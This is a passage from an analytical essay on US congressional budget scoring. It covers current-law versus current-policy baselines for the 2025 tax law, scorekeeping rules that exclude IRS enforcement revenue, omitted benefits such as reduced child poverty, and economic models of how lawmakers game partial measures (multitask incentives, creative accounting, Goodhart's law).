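The baseline also decided whether the bill met the Senate's rules. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, asked CBO whether the part of the bill containing the tax cuts would add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over the decade, and whether it would add to them after 2034. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) found that it would do both when measured against the agency's own baseline, adding nearly $3.5 trillion in the first ten years. Measured against the Senate's baseline, the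 same provisions saved $0.3 trillion and added nothing to later deficits. The Byrd rule had pushed sponsors to put expiry dates on the tax cuts of 2001 and 2017, but it no longer prevented the Senate from making them permanent.

Changing the baseline can even turn a tax increase into a tax cut in the estimates. The 2017 law suspended most people's deduction for moving expenses until the end of 2025. Under current law the deduction would then have returned, so for the bill the Senate passed, the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025) estimated that keeping the restriction would raise $13.6 billion over ten years. A current-policy baseline treats the restriction as already permanent, so only the bill's changes to it count. For an earlier Senate draft, the committee's *Estimated Revenue Effects Relative to a Current Policy Baseline* (2025) shows the same provision losing $0.9 billion.

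The larger cost was public. CBO published the two estimates a day apart, and Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) put the current-law figure in its headline. The current-policy score still mattered because the Senate applied its rules to it.

### The temporary tax breaks of 2025

The 2025 law made most of the 2017 tax cuts permanent and added new ones with expiry dates. Four new deductions apply from 2025 through 2028 and shrink at higher incomes. Workers can deduct up to $25,000 of tips and up to $12,500 of extra pay for overtime, people aged 65 and over can deduct $6,000, and buyers of new cars assembled in the United States can deduct up to $10,000 of loan interest. A higher limit on the deduction for state and local taxes lasts through 2029.

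An earlier House version of the bill shows how much the end dates lower the score. CRFB's *Permanent House Tax Cuts Come with $5.2 Trillion Price Tag* estimates that the tips deduction would cost $40 billion if it ended in 2028 and $112 billion if it were permanent. The overtime deduction would cost $124 billion if temporary and $339 billion if permanent.

The gap is far wider for the equipment write-off, which the House wanted to revive through 2029. It would have cost $37 billion as a temporary measure and $365 billion as a permanent one. A company that deducts the full price of a machine this year can't deduct any of it later, so after a temporary write-off ends, the Treasury recovers much of the lost revenue within the budget window. If the write-off is permanent, companies keep claiming it on new machines. Both the Senate's version and the final law made it permanent.

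CRFB's *Reconciliation Bill Sets up $4.8 Trillion Fiscal Cliff in 2028* estimated that extending the House version's expiring provisions would add $3.7 trillion to the debt between 2029 and 2038. Fewer tax breaks expire under the enacted law, but Congress will still have to decide whether to extend them.

In the first year, about 7.5 million tax filers claimed the deduction for tips, 29 million claimed the one for overtime and 35 million claimed the one for older people (Mascaro, *Republicans showcase their 'big beautiful bill' to voters*, 2026). In February 2026, a new bill proposed making the deduction for older people permanent (ThinkAdvisor, *New Bill Would Make $6,000 Senior Deduction Permanent*, 2026). By September, Republican candidates were warning that Democrats would reverse the tax cuts for tips and overtime (Times Republican, *Hinson, Sen. John Barrasso of Wyoming highlight GOP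 tips, overtime tax cuts*, 2026).

Congress had other priorities for reconciliation that summer. St. George (2026) reported in *Reconciliation 3.0* that the $95 billion package before Congress in July covered the Iran war, farm aid and election reform. The deduction for tips was still temporary in November 2026, according to Nevada Political Journal's *No Tax on Tips Enters Second Year in Nevada*. It is too early to say whether Congress will let these tax breaks expire, but tens of millions of people would now notice if it did.

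### Should a baseline assume that tax cuts continue?

The best argument for a current-policy baseline is that it is often the more accurate forecast. Congress extended nearly all the 2001 tax cuts and most of the 2017 ones, so projections of the national debt that assumed they would lapse were too low. People also tend to regard their current taxes as normal. Driessen (2025), in *Senate OBBBA Deficit Denial Was Decades in the Making*, suggests that the Senate's approach rested on this expectation, and notes that the Bush and Obama administrations both used current-policy baselines in their budget presentations.

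Politicians talk about tax cuts in the same way. *One Year Later* (2026), from Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's office, described Democrats' votes against the 2025 law as support for a "$5 trillion tax hike". That makes sense if the lower taxes are the baseline. But the Congress that passed the 2017 law had already scheduled most of that increase, so it was part of current law.

Supporters can also point out that CBO treats some spending more generously than tax cuts. According to CRFB's *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar*, CBO's ordinary baseline lets most temporary tax cuts expire but assumes that some expiring programmes, including food assistance and surface transportation, will continue. If Congress can renew food assistance without the whole programme counting as a new cost, it seems unfair to count the full cost of renewing a tax cut.

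A policy's cost has to be counted in a score at some point. If CBO treats a new programme as lasting when it first scores the bill, sponsors face the full ten-year cost at the start, and CBO need not count it again at renewal. In 2017, expiry dates lowered the scored cost of the tax cuts. Scoring their extension in 2025 as if those dates had never existed left out the later cost as well. CRFB therefore supports scoring future temporary policies as permanent, but warns that if CBO applied the practice to existing laws, some costs would never appear in any score.

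A score also has a different purpose from a forecast. Someone projecting the debt wants to know what Congress will probably do, but a senator voting on the 2025 bill needed to know what the bill would change. Without it or some other law, the tax cuts would have ended in December. The current-law baseline assumes that expiry, so a score against it measures the bill's effect.

The Senate's baseline was also inconsistent. It treated the expiring 2017 tax cuts as lasting but the new deductions as temporary, and both assumptions lowered the bill's measured cost. The enacted law saved about $380 billion against that baseline, according to CBO figures in House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* (2025). CBO estimated that keeping the ten temporary tax provisions would cost another $787 billion. If the Senate had assumed that those would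 continue too, the law would have shown a cost of roughly $400 billion instead of a saving.

Gale and colleagues worry most about the precedent. A future Congress could use the same baseline to make the deductions for tips and overtime permanent, and their cost after 2028 would never count against the Senate's limits.

The law still adds to the deficit. In February 2026 CBO estimated that it would increase deficits by $4.7 trillion from 2026 to 2035, including interest and economic effects. That decade is later than the one the original estimates covered. CBO also cut its revenue forecast by $4.9 trillion because of the law's tax changes. American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* attributes over 80 per cent of that reduction to extending the 2017 provisions, which the Senate had counted as costing nothing.

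### Savings from changes that were already coming

A baseline can also make savings appear when nothing has changed. CBO generally assumes that the spending Congress votes on each year will grow with inflation. Suppose a war costs $100 billion this year and the government has already decided to bring most of the troops home. Ignoring inflation, the baseline would show $1 trillion of war spending over the next decade. If the war will cost only $200 billion under the withdrawal plan, budget writers can claim $800 billion in savings without changing the plan. Budget writers did this with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and CRFB lists it as a gimmick.

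Budget writers can also claim savings from cuts that are unlikely to happen. President Trump's budget for 2019 assumed $1.5 trillion of cuts to domestic and other non-defence spending, although he had just signed a law increasing that spending. About $900 billion of those cuts were not assigned to a programme or even an agency.

Even when Congress enacts a cut, it may not last. The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 raised spending limits immediately and offset the cost with $85 billion of savings, of which $47 billion was due in the last two years of the window. Congress later repealed one of the delayed savings, a reduction in military pensions, and replaced it with an extension of automatic spending cuts that would come even later.

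### Expiry dates with a purpose

Some policies should be temporary. Governments use short-term tax cuts and spending to support the economy in a recession or help an area recover from a disaster, and a score that treated these measures as permanent would exaggerate their cost. A trial programme may also need an end date, so officials can see whether it works before they commit to it. The 2025 law's savings accounts for children include a pilot of this kind, a $1,000 federal contribution for children born from 2025 through 2028.

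Kysar reports that some supporters defended the 2001 sunsets on similar grounds, arguing that a deadline would let Congress reconsider the tax cuts if the economy changed. Critics replied that families and companies could not plan around taxes that might change in a few years, which would weaken any benefit to investment. The supporters' argument is easier to accept when sponsors say what they would need to see before extending a policy. Bartlett's remark about a trap suggests that the Bush administration had already decided whether to extend the cuts.

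Short deadlines can also make Congress pay for more of its policies, if each extension counts as a new cost. For years, Medicare's payment formula called for steep cuts in doctors' fees, and Congress repeatedly passed short-term laws to prevent them. CRFB reports that when Congress passed these fixes yearly, it paid for them 98 per cent of the time, though some of the offsets, such as pension relief in 2010, were weak. The permanent fix that Congress debated in 2015 would add $140 billion to deficits in its first decade and more than $500 billion over two decades.

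## What do official scores leave out, and how does that change what is proposed?

Moving a payment date or adding a sunset makes a bill look cheaper than it is. But even an accurate score can mislead lawmakers, because it estimates only federal costs over ten years and leaves out much of what a policy does. A bill that prevents disease or lifts children out of poverty may score as pure cost, which gives its sponsors a reason to shrink it once opponents can cite the score against it.

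### What falls outside the total

Because most scores stop after ten years, Sarin notes, a policy with costs in the first year and benefits in the eleventh scores the same as one with equal costs and no benefits. Preventive health care often follows this pattern, since screening costs money now and may save on treatment decades later. In November 2026 the House was due to vote on a bill that would let Congress ask CBO for 30-year estimates of such savings. According to Bureaucracy Times' *A 30-Year Savings Estimate That Counts for Nothing, by Design* (2026), the longer estimates would be supplementary, and Congress could not use them to enforce its budget rules.

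Even within the ten years, the score counts only federal money. American Action Forum's *CBO Scoring of Preventive Health Measures* notes that the score leaves out longer lives, pain avoided and quality of life. The score also omits costs to states and households. Suppose Congress stopped paying $5 billion a year towards a programme and the states paid it instead. The federal score would show $50 billion of savings over ten years, though taxpayers would pay the same total. The score would also be the same if the states refused and families lost $50 billion of help.

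Most scores also leave out effects on the size of the economy. In 2021 CBO estimated that federal subsidies for universal preschool would cost $109 billion over a decade. Analysts making such an estimate have to predict which states will take part and how many parents will enrol their children, but the usual conventions keep them from counting any economic growth that results if those parents work more.

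Leaving out economic effects can make a proposal that saves money score as a cost. *Dynamic Scoring* (Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams, 2024) examines a change in the number of high-skilled immigrants the law allows. A larger population affects the budget far more than anything a conventional estimate includes, and in the opposite direction. CBO sometimes makes an exception for immigration bills. In 2014 it counted the taxes that almost a million additional residents would pay under one visa bill, and Sarin reports that it found net savings of $110 billion. But a small cost can still stop a proposal. In 2022 a congressional source told Forbes that the House Rules Committee had blocked an amendment on visas for scientists with doctorates because CBO said it would cost $1 billion over ten years.

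### Why paying for tax collectors scores as a loss

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects nearly all federal revenue, about $4.9 trillion a year. In the decade before 2022, its budget fell by more than a fifth after inflation, and audits of millionaires fell by more than 80 per cent. The IRS projected that taxpayers would fail to pay $688 billion of the tax they owed for 2021. In 2022 Congress gave the agency almost $80 billion to spend over the following decade, much of it on enforcement. CBO expected the money to bring in far more than it cost, but the official score included only the cost.

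Official scores leave out some revenue and savings because of shared rules that date from 1997. The Congressional Budget Office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the two budget committees must all agree to any change in these rules, according to OMB's *Scorekeeping Guidelines* (2025). When a law provides mandatory money for running a programme, Guideline 14 forbids scorers to count any extra revenue, or any reduction in mandatory spending, that results from the money.

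Guideline 3 applies to the bills that set agencies' budgets each year. It holds revenue and mandatory spending at the levels current law implies unless Congress changes the underlying law. Hiring more auditors does not change tax law, so scorers do not count the revenue they bring in. Scorers apply the guideline this way even though its text does not mention enforcement.

Under Guideline 14, scorers ignore the revenue gained when Congress gives the IRS more money, but count the revenue lost when Congress takes the money back. Arnon and Smetters (2023), in *Why are Changes to IRS Funding Always Scored as Increasing the Deficit?*, show that almost any change to this funding therefore scores as an increase in the deficit. The table gives their figures, along with CBO's estimate for H.R. 23, a bill to rescind most of the 2022 money. Amounts are in billions of dollars over ten years, and positive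 numbers in the last two columns are increases in the deficit.

| Proposal | Change in spending | Change in revenue, as CBO estimated it | Official score | Deficit with revenue counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $79.6 billion (enacted in 2022) | +79.6 | +180.4 | +79.6 | −100.8 |
| Rescind $71 billion (H.R. 23) | −71 | −186 | +115 | +115 |
| Rescind $25 billion (October 2023 estimate) | −25.0 | −48.8 | +23.8 | +23.8 |
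| Rescind $14.3 billion (in a bill to aid Israel) | −14.3 | −26.8 | +12.5 | +12.5 |

CBO reported the $101 billion saving from the 2022 law in a memo item outside the official score. If Congress took the $14.3 billion away from the IRS and later gave it back, the two official scores would add up to a $26.8 billion increase in the deficit, even though the IRS would end up with the same money.

Guideline 3 does not have this asymmetry, since it excludes losses as well as gains. That may be worse for the IRS, because a committee that cuts the agency's annual budget can claim the full saving, while the score omits the tax that goes uncollected as a result.

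### How much would the auditors bring in?

Economists also disagree about how much revenue the funding would raise. In 2021 CBO estimated that $80 billion of funding would raise about $200 billion over ten years, while the Treasury estimated $400 billion. Sarin reports that outside experts expect three to five times CBO's figure. One of those estimates is her own, made with Mark Mazur, another former Treasury official. They estimate that the 2022 funding would raise $560 billion or more, possibly close to $1 trillion.

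Much of the gap comes from deterrence. An audit recovers unpaid tax for the years the auditor examines, but it may also persuade the taxpayer to report more income afterwards. Sarin cites research finding that this later revenue is more than three times what the original audit brings in. Other taxpayers may become more careful if they think an audit is likely. Sarin and Mazur argue that the official estimates do not meaningfully account for these responses and ignore the revenue from better technology and taxpayer services.

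CBO also expects returns to diminish, because an agency with more money has to move on to less profitable cases. The principle is reasonable, but the IRS may still have many profitable cases left, since it audited only 0.3 per cent of large partnerships in 2019. By one estimate, new revenue agents also need up to five years to become fully productive, so a ten-year window includes many of their least productive years.

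Sarin's simulation shows how much estimated enforcement revenue depends on deterrence. CBO's estimate totals about $204 billion over ten years. If each dollar collected directly through enforcement leads other taxpayers, or the same ones in later years, to pay one more dollar, the simulated ten-year total is about $1.06 trillion. If it leads them to pay three more, the total is about $1.71 trillion. Sarin also calculates that the three-dollar case would raise more than 25 times CBO's figure by the twentieth year, but this compares twenty years of revenue with a ten-year estimate.

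The simulation assumes its rates of return, so it can't show which estimate is right. Sarin also worked on this policy at the Treasury. But the case against the guideline doesn't depend on the high estimates, because even CBO's figure implies that the money more than pays for itself.

### The child tax credit

In 2021 Congress expanded the child tax credit for one year. It raised the maximum from $2,000 a child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older children, sent the money out monthly, and paid the full amount to families whose tax bills were too small to use it. JCT estimated the cost at $110 billion, but its score did not include the effect on child poverty. The Census Bureau found that child poverty fell by 46 per cent that year, to a record low of about 5 per cent, and attributed most of the fall to the credit.

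President Biden then proposed making the changes permanent. JCT estimated that this would cost $1.25 trillion over ten years. A separate analysis of the proposal's economic effects added $113 billion, mainly because JCT expected parents to work slightly less. JCT acknowledged that its model left out any long-run benefits from lower child poverty. The model also left out the skills parents might lose if they stopped working, an omission that made the credit look better.

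Those long-run benefits could be large. Sarin cites economists who estimated that child poverty costs the United States nearly 4 per cent of national output each year, through lower productivity, more crime and worse health. But they could not separate the effects of low income from those of schools, neighbourhoods and family circumstances, so their estimate doesn't show how much of the loss a cash payment would prevent.

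Congress let the expansion lapse, and child poverty more than doubled in 2022, though other pandemic relief had also ended. Sarin argues that lawmakers failed to weigh the benefits partly because JCT had not measured them. The score probably mattered, since opponents cited the price. But researchers published estimates of the effect on poverty while the payments were still going out, so the information was available. Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed, wanted a work requirement as well as a lower cost, and a broader score might not have changed his mind about the work requirement.

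### Drafting to a target

Bressman and Gluck's survey of congressional drafters is more direct evidence that scores affect the content of bills. Sarin reports that the survey found drafters "routinely change bill text to bring legislation within a budgetary goal". Drafters often named CBO's scoring as a reason for revising a bill or leaving its wording ambiguous.

Two recent bills suggest how scores can affect the public. In August 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy said that a high CBO score had stalled his bipartisan bill to combat hepatitis C, according to Roll Call's *Cassidy’s hepatitis C bill delayed over CBO score* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Narrowed the Richard Star Act by $65 Billion* (2026) reports that CBO's estimate for that veterans' bill fell from $78 billion to $12.75 billion because lawmakers removed benefits, and that the narrower bill was close to getting a House vote.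 Sponsors may have had other reasons for the change, but it did lower the bill's cost, and it left out benefits that some veterans would have received.

Sarin argues more broadly that the omissions favour small government. Spending on children, the climate or tax collection costs money early and brings benefits later, often ones that never reach the Treasury. Scorers can therefore apply the rules neutrally and still make public investment look worse than it is. Sarin blames the rules and the lawmakers who ask for little besides a cost estimate, not bias among the analysts.

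She is right about investments that take decades to pay off, but the overall bias is less clear. Conventional scores leave out the growth effects of both tax cuts and spending. Leaving out interest also makes programmes that spend early look less expensive. In *Strengthening the Congressional Budget Office Will Improve Cost Estimates*, Brady estimates the interest on a $95 billion defence package that Congress enacted in 2024 at $31 billion. Congress can also ask for other measures, as it did with the number of people who would have health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. And it funded the IRS in 2022 even though the official score showed a cost of $79.6 billion.

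### The case for a narrow score

CBO explains that the scorekeepers adopted guideline 14 partly to stop sponsors from using uncertain revenue to offset near-term spending in the same bill. Without it, a committee could give an agency $1 billion for auditors, predict that they would collect $7 billion, and spend the other $6 billion immediately. If the auditors collected only $2 billion, the bill would add $5 billion to the deficit even though its score showed no net cost.

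But guideline 14 excludes well-supported savings along with wishful ones. It has critics on more than one side of politics. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, also finds the guideline's asymmetry strange.

A similar argument concerns dynamic scoring, which would include economic effects in the official estimate. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, and his co-authors see no basic economic difference between the responses that scorers count and those they exclude. Someone whose benefits are cut might stop claiming them and take a job, perhaps as part of the same decision, but a conventional score includes only the first response. Elmendorf and his co-authors also argue that the excluded effects are not always more uncertain than the included ones, and that leaving them out can bias an estimate.

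But they take the practical objections seriously. CBO and JCT often work at short notice, and dynamic estimates take much longer than conventional ones. In some areas the research is too thin to support a credible figure. When CBO studied three ways of cutting food assistance in 2015, it needed detailed analysis just to tell whether some of them would make people work more or less.

The House has tried to limit the work by requiring dynamic estimates, where practicable, mainly for bills whose effects exceed 0.25 per cent of national output in any year, now about $70 billion to $100 billion. Very few of the roughly 2,700 CBO estimates published between 2019 and January 2024 were for bills that large. A modest research programme could improve growth for decades without coming near the threshold.

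Growth estimates also attract political pressure. According to Brady, Republicans have sought them for changes in tax rates, while Democrats have sought them for spending on health care, education and infrastructure. Each party has an interest in optimistic assumptions about its own policies. Those assumptions can mislead, because a policy may increase investment without raising much net revenue. Sarin cites research estimating that the 2017 corporate tax cuts would increase companies' domestic capital by about 7 per cent in the long run, but that the cost of more generous deductions would offset almost all the extra revenue.

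### How a broader score makes room for manipulation

One assumption can be enough to change a score completely, even for an effect that scorers already count. People can avoid capital gains tax for years by holding on to their shares or property, so the revenue from a higher rate depends on how many sales they put off. Economists measure this with an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage fall in taxable gains for each 1 per cent rise in the tax rate. The Budget Lab at Yale, a research group that Sarin helps to lead, estimated the ten-year revenue from raising the rate on long-term gains to 25 per cent:

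| Elasticity | Ten-year revenue |
|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | $557.5 billion |
| 0.22 | $409.1 billion |
| 0.5 | $231.9 billion |
| 0.68 | $124.2 billion |
| 0.9 | −$1.1 billion |

Each additional effect in a score requires more assumptions like this one. If scorers had to count deterrence in full, their estimate of the revenue from $80 billion of IRS funding could be anywhere from about $200 billion to $1.7 trillion. A committee that persuaded them to use the highest figure instead of the lowest would have $1.5 trillion more to spend without changing tax collection at all.

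Publishing a range would be more candid, but it might not remove the temptation. When he was CBO's director, Elmendorf wrote that people who wanted a smaller estimate tended to quote the bottom of a range, and those who wanted a larger one quoted the top.

A score that counts only some of a policy's effects encourages lawmakers to neglect the rest, much as paying a worker for only one of several tasks encourages neglect of the others. Counting more effects requires more assumptions, which lawmakers can dispute, but this is less of a problem when the evidence is good. For example, audits produce records of what they collect, so scorers could include that revenue with less risk than estimates of what children who have not yet started school will earn as adults.

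### The Anti-Fraud Fund Act

A current bill shows why both concerns matter. Representative Blake Moore and six other Republicans introduced the *Anti-Fraud Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on July 21, 2026. It would spend $7 billion a year for four years on a programme that investigates fraud in Medicare and Medicaid. The sponsors cite a preliminary CBO estimate that this $28 billion would produce net savings of at least $168 billion over ten years (House Budget Committee, *Chairman Arrington, Health Care Task Force Chair Blake Moore Introduce Legislation*, 2026).

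The sponsors describe this as a return of seven dollars for every dollar spent. Their article, which Capitol Releases republished, puts the total recovered or prevented at $196 billion. That is seven times the spending, but the net gain is six times the spending. CRFB's *Health Fraud Bill Would Save $168 Billion* (2026) supports more money for fraud investigations but notes that the claimed return is well above past estimates, including the health department's.

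CBO had not published a formal estimate by early December. Bureaucracy Times' *The $168 Billion the Budget Rules Won't Let Anyone Spend* (2026) describes slides that CBO released in November on how it models the programme. CBO expects the first dollar above current funding to return more than ten dollars, with smaller returns as funding grows. But under guideline 14, it would report the savings as "nonscorable" and leave them out of the figures that Congress uses for enforcement. The official score would probably show a cost of $28 billion. Democrats' IRS funding was treated the same way in 2022, so it is hard to see this particular rule as a bias against progressive policy.

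The rule guards against Congress spending savings that may not arrive, a risk the bill also illustrates. According to Bureaucracy Times, House Republicans had been discussing since the spring whether savings from fighting fraud could pay for the Iran war. If the $168 billion counted, it would cover the $95 billion package that the House took up in July, with $73 billion to spare. If the investigators instead brought back $2.50 for each dollar spent on them, the average that CBO's $200 billion estimate implied for the IRS, the net gain would be $42 billion. The investigators would still be worth hiring, but the gain would pay for less than half the package.

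The guideline allows some savings from fighting fraud to be counted. In 2014 CBO counted about $6 billion in savings from provisions of the Affordable Care Act that changed the anti-fraud rules, but nothing from the extra money for enforcement. Sponsors who need an offset therefore have a reason to rewrite the rules instead of paying for investigators, even when the investigators would recover more.

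## Why does pursuing a partial score lead to manipulation and neglect?

Congress has moved payments past a deadline to improve a score, and it has trimmed programmes whose benefits the score left out. Economists have a separate model for each practice. According to work on Goodhart's law, both can also appear when nobody is trying to game the score, because someone picks the best-scoring proposal from many.

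### Two tasks and one stock of effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed salary, expected them to drop creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Most economic models of pay could not easily account for this objection because they treated work as a single task.

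Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on basic skills, which a test measures, and t₂ hours on creative thinking, which no test measures. The school pays a fixed salary β plus a bonus α for each point of the test result, and the result equals t₁ plus random noise. The personal cost of the work, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total hours. On average, then, the teacher gains

αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂).

Moving an hour from t₂ to t₁ leaves total hours unchanged, so it takes no extra effort and raises the teacher's pay by α. If α is above zero, however small, the teacher keeps moving hours until t₂ reaches zero. A larger bonus only adds hours of test preparation.

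Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work willingly without a bonus. Suppose a teacher is happy to prepare lessons for ten hours a week, and the benefit to pupils is the hours spent on the test multiplied by the hours spent on the unmeasured task, so pupils need some of both. On a fixed salary, the teacher doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will agree to five and five, for a benefit of 25. With a bonus, the teacher might work twelve hours but would spend them all on the test, for a benefit of zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract of this type pays no bonus.

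Tasks usually compete less completely than this. For the general case they derive the best bonus, which can be written as

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²D).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured one gains. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise in the test, and D is how quickly extra measured work becomes burdensome. The bonus should therefore be smaller when the test is noisy, but whether there should be a bonus at all depends on the numerator.

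If the test has no noise, with B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2, the best bonus is 1 when the tasks don't compete (k = 0), 0.5 when k is 0.25, and zero when k is 0.5. When k is above 0.5, the school would do better to penalise high test results. If the tasks help each other (k is negative), the best bonus is higher than it would be for the measured task alone.

For a committee with a dollar target, the measured task is limiting the ten-year deficit, and an unmeasured one might be raising children's later earnings. These tasks compete more for money than for time, and every dollar spent on the children counts against the target. This fits drafters' accounts of rewriting bills to reach a budget number. But voters also reward some benefits that the score leaves out, so legislators have reasons to provide them that the teacher in the model lacks.

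Some evidence from business fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of whether electronics manufacturers sell through their own staff or through independent agents on commission. Difficulty in measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a manufacturer would use its own staff. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to look after it. None of these studies was an experiment, and the firms may have differed in other ways.

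### Real cuts or accounting tricks

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. This teacher was raising the score without teaching, rather than neglecting one kind of teaching for another.

*Good, Bad or Ugly?* (Milesi-Ferretti, 2000) models governments with the same option. A fiscal rule limits the measured deficit, which can differ from the true deficit because governments have some room for creative accounting. The chance of detection depends on how large the trick is and how transparent the budget is.

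A simplified version shows the choice. A government has to reduce its measured deficit by R, using real cuts of a and accounting tricks of g, so a + g = R. Real cuts cost it ½ka² in lost support, where k is now the political pain of cutting. Tricks have an expected cost of ½qg², where q combines the chance of detection with the penalty that follows. The government spends least when one more dollar of either would hurt equally, so that ka = qg. This gives

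a = Rq / (k + q) and g = Rk / (k + q).

If the rule demands a reduction of $10 billion, the split depends on the two costs:

| Situation | k | q | Real cuts | Tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts and tricks equally costly | 1 | 1 | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Recession makes cuts three times as painful | 3 | 1 | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Audits make tricks three times as costly | 1 | 3 | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
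| Tricks carry no penalty | 1 | 0 | $0 | $10.0 billion |

*What do deficits tell us about debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2006) reports that Milesi-Ferretti's full model similarly predicts more creative accounting when the rule is harder to obey and less when the consequences of getting caught are worse. The model also implies that the best rule is stricter where tricks are possible. In the simplified version with equal costs, a legislature that wants $10 billion of real cuts has to demand $20 billion.

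In the full model, though, more transparency can do harm when a budget is already very open, as von Hagen and Wolff explain. A rigid rule can stop a government from letting its deficit widen in a recession, when higher spending and lower taxes would help. Some creative accounting gives the government a way around the rule, and more transparency can remove that flexibility.

The European Union limits its members' deficits to 3 per cent of national output and their debt to 60 per cent, and comparing the two figures can reveal possible manipulation. If a country reports a deficit of €2 billion but its debt grows by €4 billion, the unexplained €2 billion is called a stock-flow adjustment. Exchange rates and asset purchases can produce such gaps for ordinary reasons, but these gaps should roughly cancel out over time. Von Hagen and Wolff found that by 2003 Greece owed 43 per cent of national output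 more than its past deficits implied. Finland's gap was larger, at 64 per cent, but Finland had been using budget surpluses to buy assets, so a gap does not prove manipulation.

The timing is better evidence, because von Hagen and Wolff found that governments lowered their reported deficits by increasing these adjustments after the European rules took effect. The effect was strongest for the part of the deficit that comes from recessions, when real cuts hurt most.

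The main prediction about transparency is that, for a given penalty for breaking the rule, a more transparent budget leads to more real adjustment. Alt, Lassen and Wehner point out in *Moral Hazard in an Economic Union* (2012) that this prediction went largely untested for years. Their later paper, *It Isn't Just about Greece* (2014), studied 14 countries from 1990 to 2007 and found that the European rules increased unexplained debt in countries with opaque budgets but not in those with transparent ones. In Portugal, one of their cases, the government had classed regular subsidies to seven public enterprises as purchases of shares, which kept them out of the deficit. The EU's statistical agency questioned some €7.4 billion of these subsidies in 2002.

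This supports the prediction, but the measure of transparency does not change over time. Countries with open budgets may also have had stronger courts or more demanding voters.

The record in Congress suggests that detection alone does little. CBO publicly reported the costs that pension smoothing and the 2025 tax bill kept out of the totals, and Congress applied its rules to those totals anyway. The sponsors lost so little when others saw what they had done that q was close to zero.

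### Picking the highest score

Goodhart's law comes from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The effect requires only a choice among many options, so it can occur even when no teacher is chasing a bonus and no government is hiding a deficit.

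Suppose an official has n policy proposals and picks the one with the highest score. Each score S equals the proposal's true value V plus an error E. Value and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so when n is 10, the highest score averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2.

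Value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of any score. The winner of ten proposals is therefore worth about 1.1. Its score overstates its value, but picking from more proposals still helps. With 1,000 proposals, the winner scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3.

Now suppose that one proposal in fifty, at random, carries a trick that adds 3 to its score and takes 1 from its value:

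| Number of proposals | Winner's score, no tricks | Winner's value, no tricks | Winner's score, with tricks | Chance the winner carries the trick | Winner's value, with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.09 | 2.4 | 13% | 0.86 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 1.44 | 3.3 | 27% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 4.1 | 50% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 5.7 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.72 | 6.9 | 98% | 0.99 |

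As the number of proposals grows from 30 to 1,000, the winning score rises from 3.3 to 5.7 but the winner's average value falls by a third, so an official who watched only the scores would think the search was going well.

The trick is rare among all the proposals but common among those with high scores. About 4 per cent of proposals with a score of 2 use it, compared with about 46 per cent at a score of 4 and about 95 per cent at a score of 6. A proposal without the trick that scores S is worth S/2 on average. The trick adds 3 to a proposal's score and takes 1 from its value, so a proposal that scores S with it is worth (S − 3)/2 − 1 on average, which is 2.5 less.

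The winner's value is rising again when the search reaches 10,000 proposals, because nearly every winner now uses the trick. The official is in effect choosing among tricked proposals, and a longer search finds better ones. The harm from the trick is fixed at 1, so these gains can make up for it. But the winner is worth 0.99, while the same search without tricks would have found one worth 2.72.

The trick could be to delay a payment until after the budget window ends, which does some harm to the people waiting for it. It could also be to remove a benefit that the score does not count, which would be an example of neglect. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, even if nobody wrote the proposal to mislead.

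### When errors are extreme

With normal errors, an error of six standard deviations turns up about once in a billion draws. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, huge errors are still rare but not nearly that rare, and a long enough search will find them. Majka and El-Mhamdi show how much depends on this. They examine what happens to average value as the official accepts only proposals above a higher and higher score, and they combine their own results with earlier ones that assumed errors were unrelated to value:

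| True value | Error | Average value as the required score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | Light-tailed (both normal) | Keeps rising |
| Heavy-tailed | Light-tailed, unrelated to value | Keeps rising, and the score stays informative |
| Light-tailed | Heavy-tailed, unrelated to value | Stops improving |
| Light-tailed | Heavy-tailed, largest where value is low | Falls to its minimum |
| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed, unrelated to value | Depends on which tail is heavier |

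When value and error are both normal, they show that the average value of the accepted proposals approaches a fixed fraction of the required score. If v is the variance of value, e the variance of error and c their covariance (how far they move together), that fraction is

(v + c) / (v + e + 2c).

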